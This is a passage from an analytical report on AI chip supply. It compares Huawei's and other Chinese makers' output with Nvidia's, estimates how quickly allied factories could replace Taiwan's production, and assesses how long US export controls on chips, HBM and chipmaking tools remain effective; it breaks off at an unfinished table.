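H100e understates Huawei's position in decoding, which depends mainly on memory speed. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output of chips with Chinese HBM is 1.4% of Nvidia's output in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028, compared with about 0.5% and 1% by arithmetic speed. Counting all 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, including those with foreign memory, raises that year's bandwidth figure to between 5% and 6%.

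Bandwidth has risen more slowly than arithmetic speed from one chip generation to the next, so a company three or four years behind on chips is less far behind on bandwidth. That makes Huawei a more serious supplier for chatbots and other services than for work that is limited by arithmetic. Even measured by bandwidth, Nvidia's output in 2028 is about 30 times Huawei's.

The comparison also depends on price. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000, which would make them equal in bandwidth per dollar. In September, Reuters reported a price of more than $37,000 for the 950DT. At that price, it provides about half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300 and about a sixth as much arithmetic per dollar.

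### Large systems

Huawei makes up for weak chips by linking many of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due in the last quarter of 2026, will link up to 8,192 chips, compared with 384 in its CloudMatrix system and 72 in Nvidia's usual rack. A full SuperPoD of 950s would match the arithmetic speed of about 17 racks of Nvidia's B300s.

Linking the chips adds no compute to the national total, but it can reduce the time chips spend waiting for one another, depending on the network. In Nvidia's rack, all the chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time. Huawei managed this across 384 chips but can't do it across the 8,192 in the SuperPoD, which are divided into eight pods of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack. Data between distant chips passes through shared links, which can become congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network, but Epoch AI notes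 that Huawei does not publish the figures that would show how much data gets across it.

This design suits mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Spreading the experts over thousands of chips lets each chip hold fewer of them, which helps when single chips are weak. The chips exchange many tiny messages, 96% of them only two bytes according to Huawei, so the number of messages a chip can handle matters more than the speed of a single link. Training a large model on many chips, by contrast, involves moving large blocks of data, and that traffic is harder to keep within one part of the network.

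Huawei can't build many of these systems. The 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI estimates for 2026 would fill only 39 SuperPoDs. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, assumed much higher Huawei production but still projected fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027. It projected that Nvidia would make almost 300,000 racks over the same period.

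### Software

Engineers program Nvidia's chips with a mature set of tools called CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, came out in 2018 and is harder to use. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with Huawei engineers on site, could not complete a run, and went back to Nvidia.

Running a finished model is easier than training one. McGuire reports that DeepSeek researchers found the 910C performs 60% as well as an H100, although its rating is about 80% of the H100's. If every Ascend lost a quarter of its rated performance, Huawei's 880,000 H100e in 2026 would fall to about 660,000, less than 3% of Nvidia's output. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on a single test by one company, and good engineers could reduce the loss.

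Software can also make a much bigger difference than this. On one Nvidia rack, changing only the program that runs the model raised the output per chip almost fivefold, from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens a second. Chinese companies have a strong incentive to find similar gains on Ascends because they can't get enough other chips. Huawei has published much of CANN's code, and the 950 has new circuits that support CUDA's style of programming. As more companies use Ascends, they will find more faults for Huawei to fix. Nvidia improved its software in the same way, by working with the most demanding customers, who still buy from it.

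If CANN improves quickly, Huawei's real output could grow faster than its H100e. But the gain from keeping its chips busier is limited. Recovering the whole quarter in the example above would raise Huawei's share by about one percentage point.

### Other estimates

Published estimates of Huawei's output differ widely, partly because reports often confuse dies with chips, and a chip like the 910C contains two dies. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a September 2025 Bloomberg report in Gulf News, reported that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026. That meant 600,000 910Cs and 100,000 of a new four-die chip, or 700,000 chips. Huawei now expects to ship more than twice as many Ascend chips, partly because it put slower memory into half of them.

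McGuire gave a median case of one million Ascends in 2026 and an aggressive case of two million, with 950s making up half of each. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than half of them from Huawei. The table counts a 910C as 0.8 H100e and a 950 as 0.5, and uses 0.6 per chip where the mix is unknown, so the last two columns are rough.

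| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei chips | H100e | Share of Nvidia's 23 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 0.20–0.24 million | About 1% |
| Huawei's 2025 plan, from Gulf News | 700,000 | About 0.6 million | 2–3% |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 0.65 million | About 3% |
| DIGITIMES | More than 1.06 million | More than 0.6 million | About 3% or more |
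| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 0.88 million | Under 4% |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 2 million | 1.3 million | 5–6% |

The highest estimate of Huawei's chip output is seven times the lowest, but none puts Huawei above 6% of Nvidia's compute. McGuire's own estimates of Huawei's share are similar. In the aggressive case, Huawei falls from about 5% of Nvidia's output in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's chips get faster much sooner than Huawei's.

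The people who publish these numbers often have a stake in them. While seeking permission to sell its chips in China, Nvidia gave the US government a report, later obtained by The Wire China, that put Huawei's 2025 sales at one million chips and warned that Huawei could meet global demand. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Congress in 2025 that China could make only 200,000 advanced AI chips. Huawei shipped about 812,000, so Nvidia's figure was closer, but its report left out how much slower Huawei's chips were. Lennart Heim, a researcher quoted in The Wire China's article, noted that a stockpile of two to three million Huawei chips is small beside the more than 60 million 910C-equivalents that American companies will have produced in 2025 and 2026.

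### Cambricon and other Chinese designers

Several Chinese companies besides Huawei make AI chips. In 2025, Alibaba's chip company T-Head shipped about 265,000, while Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin shipped about 116,000 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX shipped fewer than 100,000 each.

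Cambricon has the most ambitious plans. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that the company hopes to ship up to 300,000 of its two best chips, the Siyuan 590 and 690. ByteDance places more than half of Cambricon's orders. SMIC makes the chips on its 7-nanometre-class process, and only about 20% of the largest dies work. The simple yield formula gives a similar figure, 18%, for a 665-square-millimetre die, so the defect rate assumed in the illustrative figures for Huawei may be roughly right.

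Cambricon needs the same SMIC wafers as Huawei, so some of its gains will come at Huawei's expense. It also has the same trouble finding HBM. TrendForce warned in December 2025 that competition for wafers could sharply limit Cambricon's growth. ByteDance also buys from Iluvatar CoreX, which has doubled its deliveries to the company to 100,000 chips this year, one person told Reuters.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI compute production. On that basis, all Chinese designers together would produce about 1.1 million H100e in 2026, or just under 5% of Nvidia's output. China's share of world output would be smaller still, because the world total also includes chips from Google, Amazon and AMD.

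### Why 90% of the home market is a small amount

In June 2026, TrendForce expected Chinese chips to take 79% of China's AI server market that year, with 56% going to chip companies such as Huawei and 23% to chips that internet companies design for themselves (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). By August, TrendForce (2026) expected Chinese chips to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market.

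Chinese makers' share of the AI chips sold in China rises whenever fewer foreign chips arrive, even if Chinese makers ship no more than before, so a high share doesn't show that China has nearly replaced Nvidia. In 2025 Chinese makers shipped 1.65 million of the roughly 4 million AI chips sold in China, and Nvidia shipped 2.2 million, according to IDC figures that Tom's Hardware cites. Nvidia has since officially shipped almost none there, because Washington restricts its best chips and Beijing has kept out the H200s that Washington now allows.

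Chinese suppliers' share of the home market can easily rise while that market shrinks. If every foreign supplier left, their share would reach 100% without China gaining any chips. If Chinese shipments grow by 83% in 2026, TrendForce's minimum forecast for high-end chips, they would reach about 3 million chips. If that were 90% of the market, the whole market would be about 3.4 million chips, smaller than in 2025. The exact numbers are unreliable because the calculation mixes two firms' definitions.

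DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to dominate at home but to have only about 13% of the world market in 2026. Adjusting for chip speed lowers their share further. In the first quarter of 2026, Huawei accounted for 6% of AI chips sold worldwide but only about 3% of their total compute, according to Epoch AI figures in The Wire China.

The home share excludes some of the chips Chinese companies use. They rent chips in foreign data centres, and ByteDance has trained its models on an American cloud, according to Patel and colleagues. Official sales figures also omit smuggled chips. A Chinese company can therefore buy only Chinese chips at home and still depend on Nvidia for its most demanding work.

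The investment firm Bernstein goes further, suggesting that Chinese supply could exceed China's demand by 2028, according to Wccftech. China could have such a surplus even with a small share of world supply if its companies plan to buy few chips. McGuire notes that American cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as Chinese ones, but attributes this mainly to China's chip shortage. If that is right, demand would grow as soon as more chips were available, and the surplus would probably not appear. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* also describes a widening gap between the compute China needs and what it can get.

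### Three durations for China

The durations below start in October 2022, when the United States began restricting AI chips to China. They would be about two years longer if they started in September 2020, when Huawei lost access to TSMC, and about two years shorter if they started with the HBM ban in December 2024.

| Milestone | Likely date | Time from October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First output: a data-centre AI chip with Chinese processor dies and memory | 2026–27 | 3½ to 5 years |
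| Useful volume: 100,000 H100e for one buyer, with Chinese HBM | 2027–28 | 4½ to 6 years |
| Useful volume: 1 million H100e for one buyer, with Chinese HBM | 2029–31 | 6½ to 9 years |
| Parity: as much compute as Nvidia would have sold in China | 2032–38, if growth continues | 10 to 16 years |

The early date for first output is based on the 950PR, which was in volume production by the first quarter of 2026 and probably uses CXMT's memory. The later date depends on Chinese HBM, which CXMT has only begun to make.

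A cluster of 100,000 H100e needs about 200,000 950DTs. Epoch AI's median estimate is that China will make enough HBM for 240,000 in 2026, so one buyer would have to take about five-sixths of them. With foreign memory and TSMC's dies, Huawei made several times that much compute in 2025. Chinese HBM also seems to be arriving later than Epoch AI assumed. The larger cluster would take every Ascend that can be made with Chinese HBM in 2028, when Huawei will have many other customers. Smuggled HBM could make both clusters possible a year or more sooner.

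The range for parity comes from extending the growth rates in Epoch AI's forecasts. China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If it had bought a fifth of Nvidia's compute in 2028, that would have been about 20 million H100e, and Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would be about one-twentieth of that. If Nvidia's output keeps doubling every year and Huawei's grows 3.5- to 4.2-fold a year, the pace of Epoch AI's optimistic 2030 case, Huawei would match what China would have bought in 2032 or 2033. At the slower pace expected for 2026 to 2028, about 2.8-fold a year, it would take until 2038.

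Both paths require growth that no chip industry has sustained for so long, and SMIC's wafer supply would slow that growth at some point. Parity could therefore come after the later date. But Nvidia's growth may slow too. If its output stopped growing in 2028, Huawei could reach parity in 2031 on the optimistic path, so the date depends almost as much on Nvidia's output as on China's.

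## How fast allied factories could replace Taiwan

A war, a blockade or a very large disaster in Taiwan could stop production of nearly all of Nvidia's processors, and of its American competitors' processors too.

### Taiwan's share of production

Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking range from 68% to 92%, partly because they define "advanced" differently. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the AI supply chain, gives 92% for leading-edge logic, but its source dates from 2021, before TSMC began production in Arizona. *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* (Van Gerven) reports TrendForce estimates that seem to date from 2023. They put Taiwan at 68% of capacity for processes of 16 nanometres and below, and at 80% for processes that use EUV. TrendForce expected Taiwan's share of the broader category to fall from 68% to 60% by 2027 and the American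 share to rise from 12% to 17%.

For AI chips, TSMC's share of the most advanced logic dies is near the top of the range, at about 90% according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty. TSMC also runs its newest processes only in Taiwan. Its 2-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes accounted for 41% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zhang's transcript, and its Arizona site does not use either yet.

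Packaging is at least as concentrated. *Artificial Intelligence* puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at about 90%, and ASE, the largest of the other packagers, is also Taiwanese. Perhaps 5% of the world's AI packaging capacity is outside Taiwan, but this is a guess, because published figures are broken down by company, not country.

Taiwan's share will fall slowly at best. Over the next several years, TSMC plans to build 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six plants abroad. According to the Arizona Commerce Authority, about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer processes will be in Arizona once the company completes all the fabs it had announced, but the agency gives no date.

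### What allied countries will have, and when

The table lists plants outside Taiwan that could make or package AI processors. Most of the dates are companies' targets.

| Available | Processors | AI packaging |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2026 | TSMC's first Arizona fab (4 nm); Samsung in South Korea (down to 2 nm); Intel in Arizona and Ireland | Amkor and Samsung in South Korea; Intel in New Mexico |
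| 2027 | TSMC's second Arizona fab (3 nm); Rapidus in Japan (2 nm) | No large new plant |
| 2028 | TSMC's second Kumamoto fab in Japan (3 nm) | Amkor in Arizona |
| By about 2030 | TSMC's third Arizona fab (2 nm and its successor) | Perhaps TSMC in Arizona, which has published no date |
| No date | TSMC's fourth and fifth Arizona fabs | TSMC's second Arizona packaging plant |

Europe could replace little of Taiwan's advanced production. Intel's Irish fab is the only one there that could make advanced processors, and TSMC's German joint venture will make chips for cars and industry.

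These plants are also small compared with Taiwan's. TSMC originally planned its first Arizona fab for 20,000 wafers a month. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) reported in March that TSMC had raised its target for 3-nanometre wafers, which it still makes only in Taiwan, to 165,000 a month. In 2025, Samsung's foundry sales were $12.6 billion and TSMC's were $122.5 billion (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market*, 2026). Even if Samsung gave up all its other customers, it could replace only about a tenth of TSMC's business.

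Samsung's newest process is improving but is not yet proven on large dies. Zeng reports better yields and says the process is used for a phone processor and cryptocurrency mining chips. SMIC also started with a mining chip.

### The first months

Buyers would first use up the chips that had already left Taiwan. TSMC held 82 days of inventory at the end of September 2026, but much of it was unfinished wafers that would be stuck in Taiwanese fabs. Data centres do not keep large reserves either. In Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, Amazon's chief executive says the company is earning money from new capacity as fast as it can add it. Chips in transit, in server factories and in warehouses abroad might amount to two months of normal output. Buyers would have more if they had seen the crisis coming, but with supply already short, they would have had to keep those extra chips out of their data centres.

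Many steps in chipmaking must follow one another within hours, or the wafers' exposed surfaces react with the air. A fab that lost power for a few weeks would have to scrap many of its unfinished wafers and would then need about three months to refill the line. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores only enough natural gas for a couple of weeks, so a blockade could stop the fabs without damaging them.

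Rhodium Group's *If China Attacks Taiwan* describes a minor conflict in which Chinese ships and aircraft surround the island for several weeks. The world would lose perhaps half a year of chips, but it would not need to replace the factories. An earthquake would probably do less harm, because TSMC's main sites are spread along the island from Hsinchu in the north to Tainan and Kaohsiung in the south. The rest of this section covers a much worse case, in which Taiwanese production stops permanently.

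### Wafers from Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona fab could supply AI processors sooner than any other plant outside Taiwan. It uses the same family of 4-nanometre processes used to make Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and in October 2025 Nvidia and TSMC presented the first Blackwell wafer made there. Nvidia would need to fully qualify the chip on the Arizona line but would not have to redesign it.

AI processors also need few wafers relative to their value. Suppose each of the 5.9 million chips Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026 contains two 800 mm² dies. A wafer has room for 65 of these dies, and TSMC might be able to sell 60% of them after switching off faulty cores. Nvidia would then need about 25,000 wafers a month, only slightly more than the Arizona fab's planned capacity.

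But that fab already has customers. GeekRadar reports that the fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026. If the average Apple chip measures 100 mm² and 90% of them work, Apple uses about 14,000 wafers a month. AI processors would have to replace phone chips, so either Nvidia would have to outbid Apple or the US government would have to decide who got the wafers.

Arizona would also still need things from Taiwan:

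- **Packaging.** Most AI wafers from Arizona now go to Taiwan for it. TSMC only started early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026.
- **Masks.** TSMC makes them mainly in Taiwan, so Arizona could keep printing designs whose masks it already had but would struggle to start new ones.
- **Engineers.** In ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, Hassan Khan recalls TSMC's leaders saying that the company's knowledge is centred in Taiwan. The Arizona site can run a process that already works, but it relies on colleagues in Taiwan when something unfamiliar goes wrong.
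- **Server parts.** Taiwanese companies make many of the circuit boards, power supplies and cooling parts that turn a packaged processor into a working server.

Nvidia's newer Rubin chips use a 3-nanometre process, so the first Arizona fab could not make them. Production would have to wait for the second fab, where TSMC is still installing machines with help from Taiwan. Until that fab was ready, Nvidia would have to go back to making its older Blackwell chips.

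### Moving a design to Samsung or Intel

A chip designer moving to Samsung or Intel would have to redo most of the work that follows the logic design, as in any move between foundries. Intel's newest process makes this harder because it delivers power from the back of the wafer, which changes the wiring on both sides. The circuits that connect the processor to its memory and to other chips are partly analogue, and engineers can't simply convert them from one process to another.

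Nvidia's dies are also already close to the largest size a lithography machine can print. If the new process fits 10% fewer transistors into each square millimetre, an 800 mm² die would grow to almost 890 mm², above the limit of about 850 mm². The designer would then have to remove some cores or split the chip differently.

The new layout takes roughly six to twelve months, and masks and first wafers take another four or five. Testing takes at least two months, and seven if engineers find a fault and have to make a corrected version. Qualification adds three to six months, and the first production wafers take about five months to become finished chips. The total is roughly 20 to 35 months. More engineers could speed up the layout work, but they could do little to shorten the time wafers spend in the fab.

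Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* argues that the trend towards building processors from several smaller dies should help Intel and Samsung, since a designer can give them part of a product. The designer could move the simple dies first and leave the large arithmetic dies with TSMC. That helps to spread orders in normal times, but if Taiwan's supply were cut off, the designer would lack the arithmetic dies.

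A designer can also prepare a chip for a second foundry before it needs one, as Apple did with its A9. Elon Musk said in October 2025 that both TSMC and Samsung would make Tesla's AI5 chip, which is mainly for cars and robots. No company is known to keep a leading data-centre processor ready for production at two foundries. Doing so would take hundreds of engineers away from the next product and, in a normal year, bring in no extra revenue.

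### Why AMD, Google and Amazon would not help

A buyer can switch to AMD's processors, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips if Nvidia charges too much or its chips have a design fault, although adapting software to a different chip takes work.

But TSMC makes the leading chips of all four companies. Zeng names Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs, among the customers driving demand for advanced foundry capacity. TSMC's chief executive told investors in October that everyone in AI works with his company. If production in Taiwan stopped, the four would compete for the same wafers in Arizona and the same packaging in South Korea. Each design would have to be qualified separately, so the quickest recovery would probably come from making only one or two designs, most likely Nvidia's Blackwells. Nvidia's rivals could therefore lose more than Nvidia.

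AMD has done the most to prepare. It has validated a server processor in Phoenix and plans to make the next generation there on the 2-nanometre process, though it has given no date. These are general-purpose processors, not AI accelerators, though servers need them too.

### A year-by-year estimate

The estimate below shows how much of the 2026 output of advanced AI processors could survive. It relies on these assumptions:

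- Taiwan's production stops on 1 January 2027 and does not return.
- The United States, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands stay out of direct danger, and memory is plentiful.
- Governments or prices put AI chips ahead of phone chips.
- All designers together needed about 40,000 processor wafers a month in 2026. Nvidia needed about 25,000 and had booked roughly two-thirds of TSMC's packaging capacity.
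- Arizona provides an average of 10,000 wafers a month for AI in 2027 and 25,000 in 2028, when its second fab starts a year late. Redesigned chips from Samsung and Intel help to raise the total to 45,000 in 2029 and 65,000 in 2030.
- Packaging outside Taiwan provides 5% of the 2026 total in 2027. It then doubles every two years in the slow case, doubles every year in the middle case and triples every year in the fast case.

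Output in each year is the lower of the wafer and packaging figures.

| Year | Wafers available, compared with 2026 needs | Output, slow case | Output, middle case | Output, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | About 60% | 7% | 10% | 15% |
| 2029 | About 110% | 10% | 20% | 45% |
| 2030 | About 160% | 14% | 40% | Over 100% |
| 2031 | At least 160% | 20% | 80% | Over 100% |

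The two months of chips already outside Taiwan would add about 17 percentage points in 2027. After that stock ran out, 2028 would be the worst year in the slow and middle cases. Output would return to its 2026 level in 2030 in the fast case, 2032 in the middle case and 2036 in the slow one.

In every case, packaging limits how fast allies could replace Taiwan, although it is the easier technology to build. TSMC's packaging capacity doubled about every 13 months between 2024 and 2026, so the middle case assumes that allies could match this pace, though from a much smaller base and without most of TSMC's engineers. Starting at 10% instead of 5% would make the middle case a year faster. A government seeking cheap insurance could therefore do more by paying for idle packaging lines than for another fab.

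How quickly allied factories could replace Taiwan depends heavily on whether replacement means first output, useful volume or parity. First output would take almost no time, because plants outside Taiwan already run. Useful volume for a single large project would also come quickly. If Nvidia's share of the surviving output equaled 5% of its 23 million H100e a year, it could still fill a cluster of 100,000 H100e in about a month. Parity would take much longer, because Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to double every year until 2028. If that growth would otherwise have continued, allied output in the middle case would never catch up.

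### Faster and slower forecasts

Other writers disagree mainly about how much the allies could do without Taiwan's engineers. In line with the slow case, a speaker in the ChinaTalk discussion thinks the rest of the world would be at least a decade behind, since new staff would have to relearn what TSMC keeps secret. bne IntelliNews' *A Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cripple the global semiconductor supply chain* says that a new advanced fab takes three to five years, but that it is doubtful anyone could fill the gap quickly, if at all.

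Some evidence points to a faster recovery. TSMC's first Arizona fab has reached yields similar to those in Taiwan, which shows that the company can transfer a process, though its Taiwanese staff helped. Building a fab abroad used to take TSMC about six quarters, and TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026) reports that the company is shortening this. Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, predicts that countries already investing in chip production will recover best.

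The speed would depend heavily on how many TSMC engineers were abroad at the time or could leave Taiwan. A few thousand might be enough for the allies to manage the fast case. Without them, even a fully equipped factory could sit idle for years, as Fujian Jinhua's did.

The wider economic damage could also slow recovery. In one of five scenarios that Bloomberg Economics modelled, a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world output (Insurance Journal, 2026). Asia Business Daily's *If War Breaks Out, Korea's Economy Could Shrink 23%* puts the losses at 23% for South Korea, 14.7% for Japan, 11% for China and 6.6% for the United States. Samsung, SK Hynix and Amkor have their main advanced plants in South Korea, so the assumption that the country keeps working normally is probably the most optimistic one in the estimate.

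*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) states that an invasion of Taiwan would remove the West's access to new AI chips. That is nearly right for the first two years but too strong for later ones. The paper proposes building fabs at home, which would solve only part of the problem because wafers must also be packaged before they can be used.

### The gap with China

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make just under a million H100e from Chinese memory in 2028. In the middle case, Nvidia would make about 2.3 million that year, so its lead in new chips would shrink from about 100-to-1 to just over 2-to-1. If Huawei's output kept growing 2.8-fold a year after that, it would reach nearly eight million H100e in 2030, compared with about nine million for Nvidia.

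American companies would still have their installed chips, however. Lennart Heim counts 60 million 910C-equivalents for them in 2025 and 2026, or nearly 50 million H100e, against about two million for Huawei. Adding the figures above for 2027 to 2030 reduces the ratio from more than 20 to 1 to about 5 to 1, but American companies could no longer expand their computing power quickly.

A war would probably hurt China's chipmakers too. They would lose ASML's engineers and Japanese photoresist, and allied governments would have less reason to hold back on sanctions. The comparison therefore exaggerates how far China would catch up, unless China gained something from Taiwan itself.

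In the role-playing exercise *Intelligence Rising*, participants act as governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that compute was the main factor in China's actions towards Taiwan in about a third of the most recent games, and that those actions led to an invasion and the seizure of TSMC's fabs. Western AI companies fell back significantly, and China sometimes gained if it could restart production. The games reflect what informed players consider plausible, but they don't measure how likely it is. Restarting would be hard because the fabs depend on foreign parts and service, and ASML can reportedly disable its EUV machines remotely. But captured engineers could teach SMIC a great deal even if the machines never ran again.

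### Who would control the surviving chips

Nearly all the surviving production would be in countries that already cooperate with American controls. The U.S. government would have more direct power over production than it does now, because the main source of processors would be in the United States. Scarcity would also give governments more leverage over buyers. If the United States had to decide who received each month's chips, it could attach conditions such as registration or reporting, and buyers would have no better alternative.

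Controls on HBM would matter more after the loss of Taiwan, and South Korea would be their weak point. Its memory makers would lose most of their HBM customers because there would be few processors to pair with the memory, while Huawei would still be short of HBM. They could switch some production to ordinary memory, which is scarce, but finished HBM stacks would be worth most to Chinese buyers. Samsung and SK Hynix also own large factories in China, which Beijing could threaten. In Epoch AI's extreme smuggling case, Huawei makes about 11 million H100e in 2028, almost five times Nvidia's output that year in the middle case.

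Replacing Taiwan's output with allied factories would also leave chipmaking more spread out. Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that chip registries and supply-chain monitoring are feasible only while production is concentrated. Regulators could still track three or four makers in allied countries. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that a country could build up a chip industry while party to a treaty and then withdraw. Building factories in an emergency would give several more governments that option, and the factories could keep making chips for many years.

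## How long export controls can hold

An export control works until its target can get enough of the product somewhere else. The United States restricts sales of finished AI chips, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and chipmaking machines to China, and Congress is considering tighter limits on servicing those machines. China will replace some of these much sooner than others. In the table, "useful volume" for chips and memory means enough for one buyer's cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents (H100e).

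| Control | Useful volume | Parity | What most shortens the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | 2027–28 | 2032–38, if growth continues | Rented foreign compute and smuggling |
| HBM | 2027 | About 2029–30, in quantity only | Stockpiles and smuggling |
| Etching and deposition machines | Now, in fabs that make older chips | Early 2030s, at the recent pace | Allied suppliers that the rules miss |
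| Lithography machines | 2028–38 | 2037–44 | Early purchases, and older models still on sale |
| Servicing | Now, for some older machines | 2030s, when Chinese machines can take over | Stocks of spare parts |

The HBM dates are rough estimates. A cluster of 100,000 H100e needs about a million stacks, and CXMT could make about six million in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. If China would have received a fifth of Nvidia's supply without export controls, it would have about a fifteenth of that amount in 2026 and about half in 2028. At that pace it would reach parity during 2029, or in 2030 if CXMT runs a year late. Chinese HBM would still be slower, since it is now two generations behind the best.

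The HBM ban does the most to limit China today, because Huawei could make several times as many chips if it had enough memory. But the ban will probably lose most of its effect around the end of the decade. The control on finished chips depends on the HBM ban, because Huawei could replace Nvidia's chips much sooner if it could buy foreign memory.

Lithography controls should last the longest, at least into the 2030s. They take effect slowly because SMIC already owns the machines that print its current chips. A ban on servicing would affect those machines sooner, although a fab with two years of spare parts might see little effect before 2029. Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, argues that American and allied servicing also speeds up China's work on its own immersion lithography machines, and that existing American rules allow Washington to respond.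 Servicing probably helps that work because a fab can test an unfinished lithography machine only if the foreign machines around it keep running.

### How much warning buyers get

Chinese buyers have stockpiled whenever they had time before a rule took effect. In 2020 Huawei had four months to collect chips from TSMC. In the month before the HBM ban took full effect, Samsung shipped seven million memory stacks. Allowing for packaging failures, that was enough for about 700,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, nearly as many as all the Ascends it shipped in 2025.

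BIS gave much less warning in November 2026, when it restricted the renting of chips abroad. It filed the rule on 16 November and put it into force three days later. According to Morrison Foerster, qualifying shipments already on their way got 30 days' grace, and data centres already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, but neither concession gives a company time to order more chips.

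Allied governments can also leave a gap in the controls by acting later than Washington. The United States restricted chipmaking tools in October 2022, but Japan's rules took effect in July 2023 and the Netherlands' in September 2023. ASML could ship some machines under existing licences until the end of that year. China's imports of DUV machines averaged about 45 a year from 2021 to 2024.

### Smuggled and rented chips

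Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

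Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, but even a small number matters because each one is so fast. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, has almost seven times the arithmetic speed of Huawei's Ascend 950. A hundred smuggled 72-chip Nvidia racks would have the same total arithmetic speed as nearly 50,000 Ascends.

Renting has probably provided more compute than smuggling, and until November 2026 it was mostly legal. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of having been trained on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, says this training may have taken place in data centres outside China.

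The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year. If half of that money would have paid for chips like the B300 at $40,000 each, and the rest for networking and other equipment, the lost sales would come to about 550,000 to 775,000 chips, or 1.9 to 2.6 million H100e. That is two to three times Huawei's output in 2026. Some of the lost customers may not be Chinese, so the figure for Chinese renters could be much lower.

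Technopolis News also cites critics who attribute as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China. Before the controls, China accounted for 20–25% of it. If the critics are right, the controls have mostly moved Chinese companies' Nvidia chips to other countries. Their figure is an upper limit, and they have an interest in a high estimate.

BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres linked to share work count as one towards the limit of about 750 H100s, so a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a training cluster between connected buildings. It could still use many small, unconnected sites, which would be good enough for running a chatbot but not for training a leading model.

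The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying buyers with American headquarters. Existing data centres that miss their deadline for a licence face restrictions on future exports, so the threat works only if operators value Nvidia's next chips more than their Chinese customers. They will probably continue to do so for several years, because Huawei can't yet meet demand at home and has few chips to offer a data centre in Malaysia.

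### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rules. It has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed but slightly more memory bandwidth, so it is much better suited to running models than to training them. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders it could no longer use. In July the government said it would grant licences, and in August it asked for 15% of the revenue in return. By then Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the chip and were discouraging companies from buying it.

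The H200 went through a similar cycle. After a summit with Xi Jinping in 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales, and BIS eased its licensing policy in January 2026. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and charged a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing then restricted imports. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping the chips to China but did not explain why.

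| Period | Washington | Beijing | Nvidia's sales of the chip to China |
|---|---|---|---|
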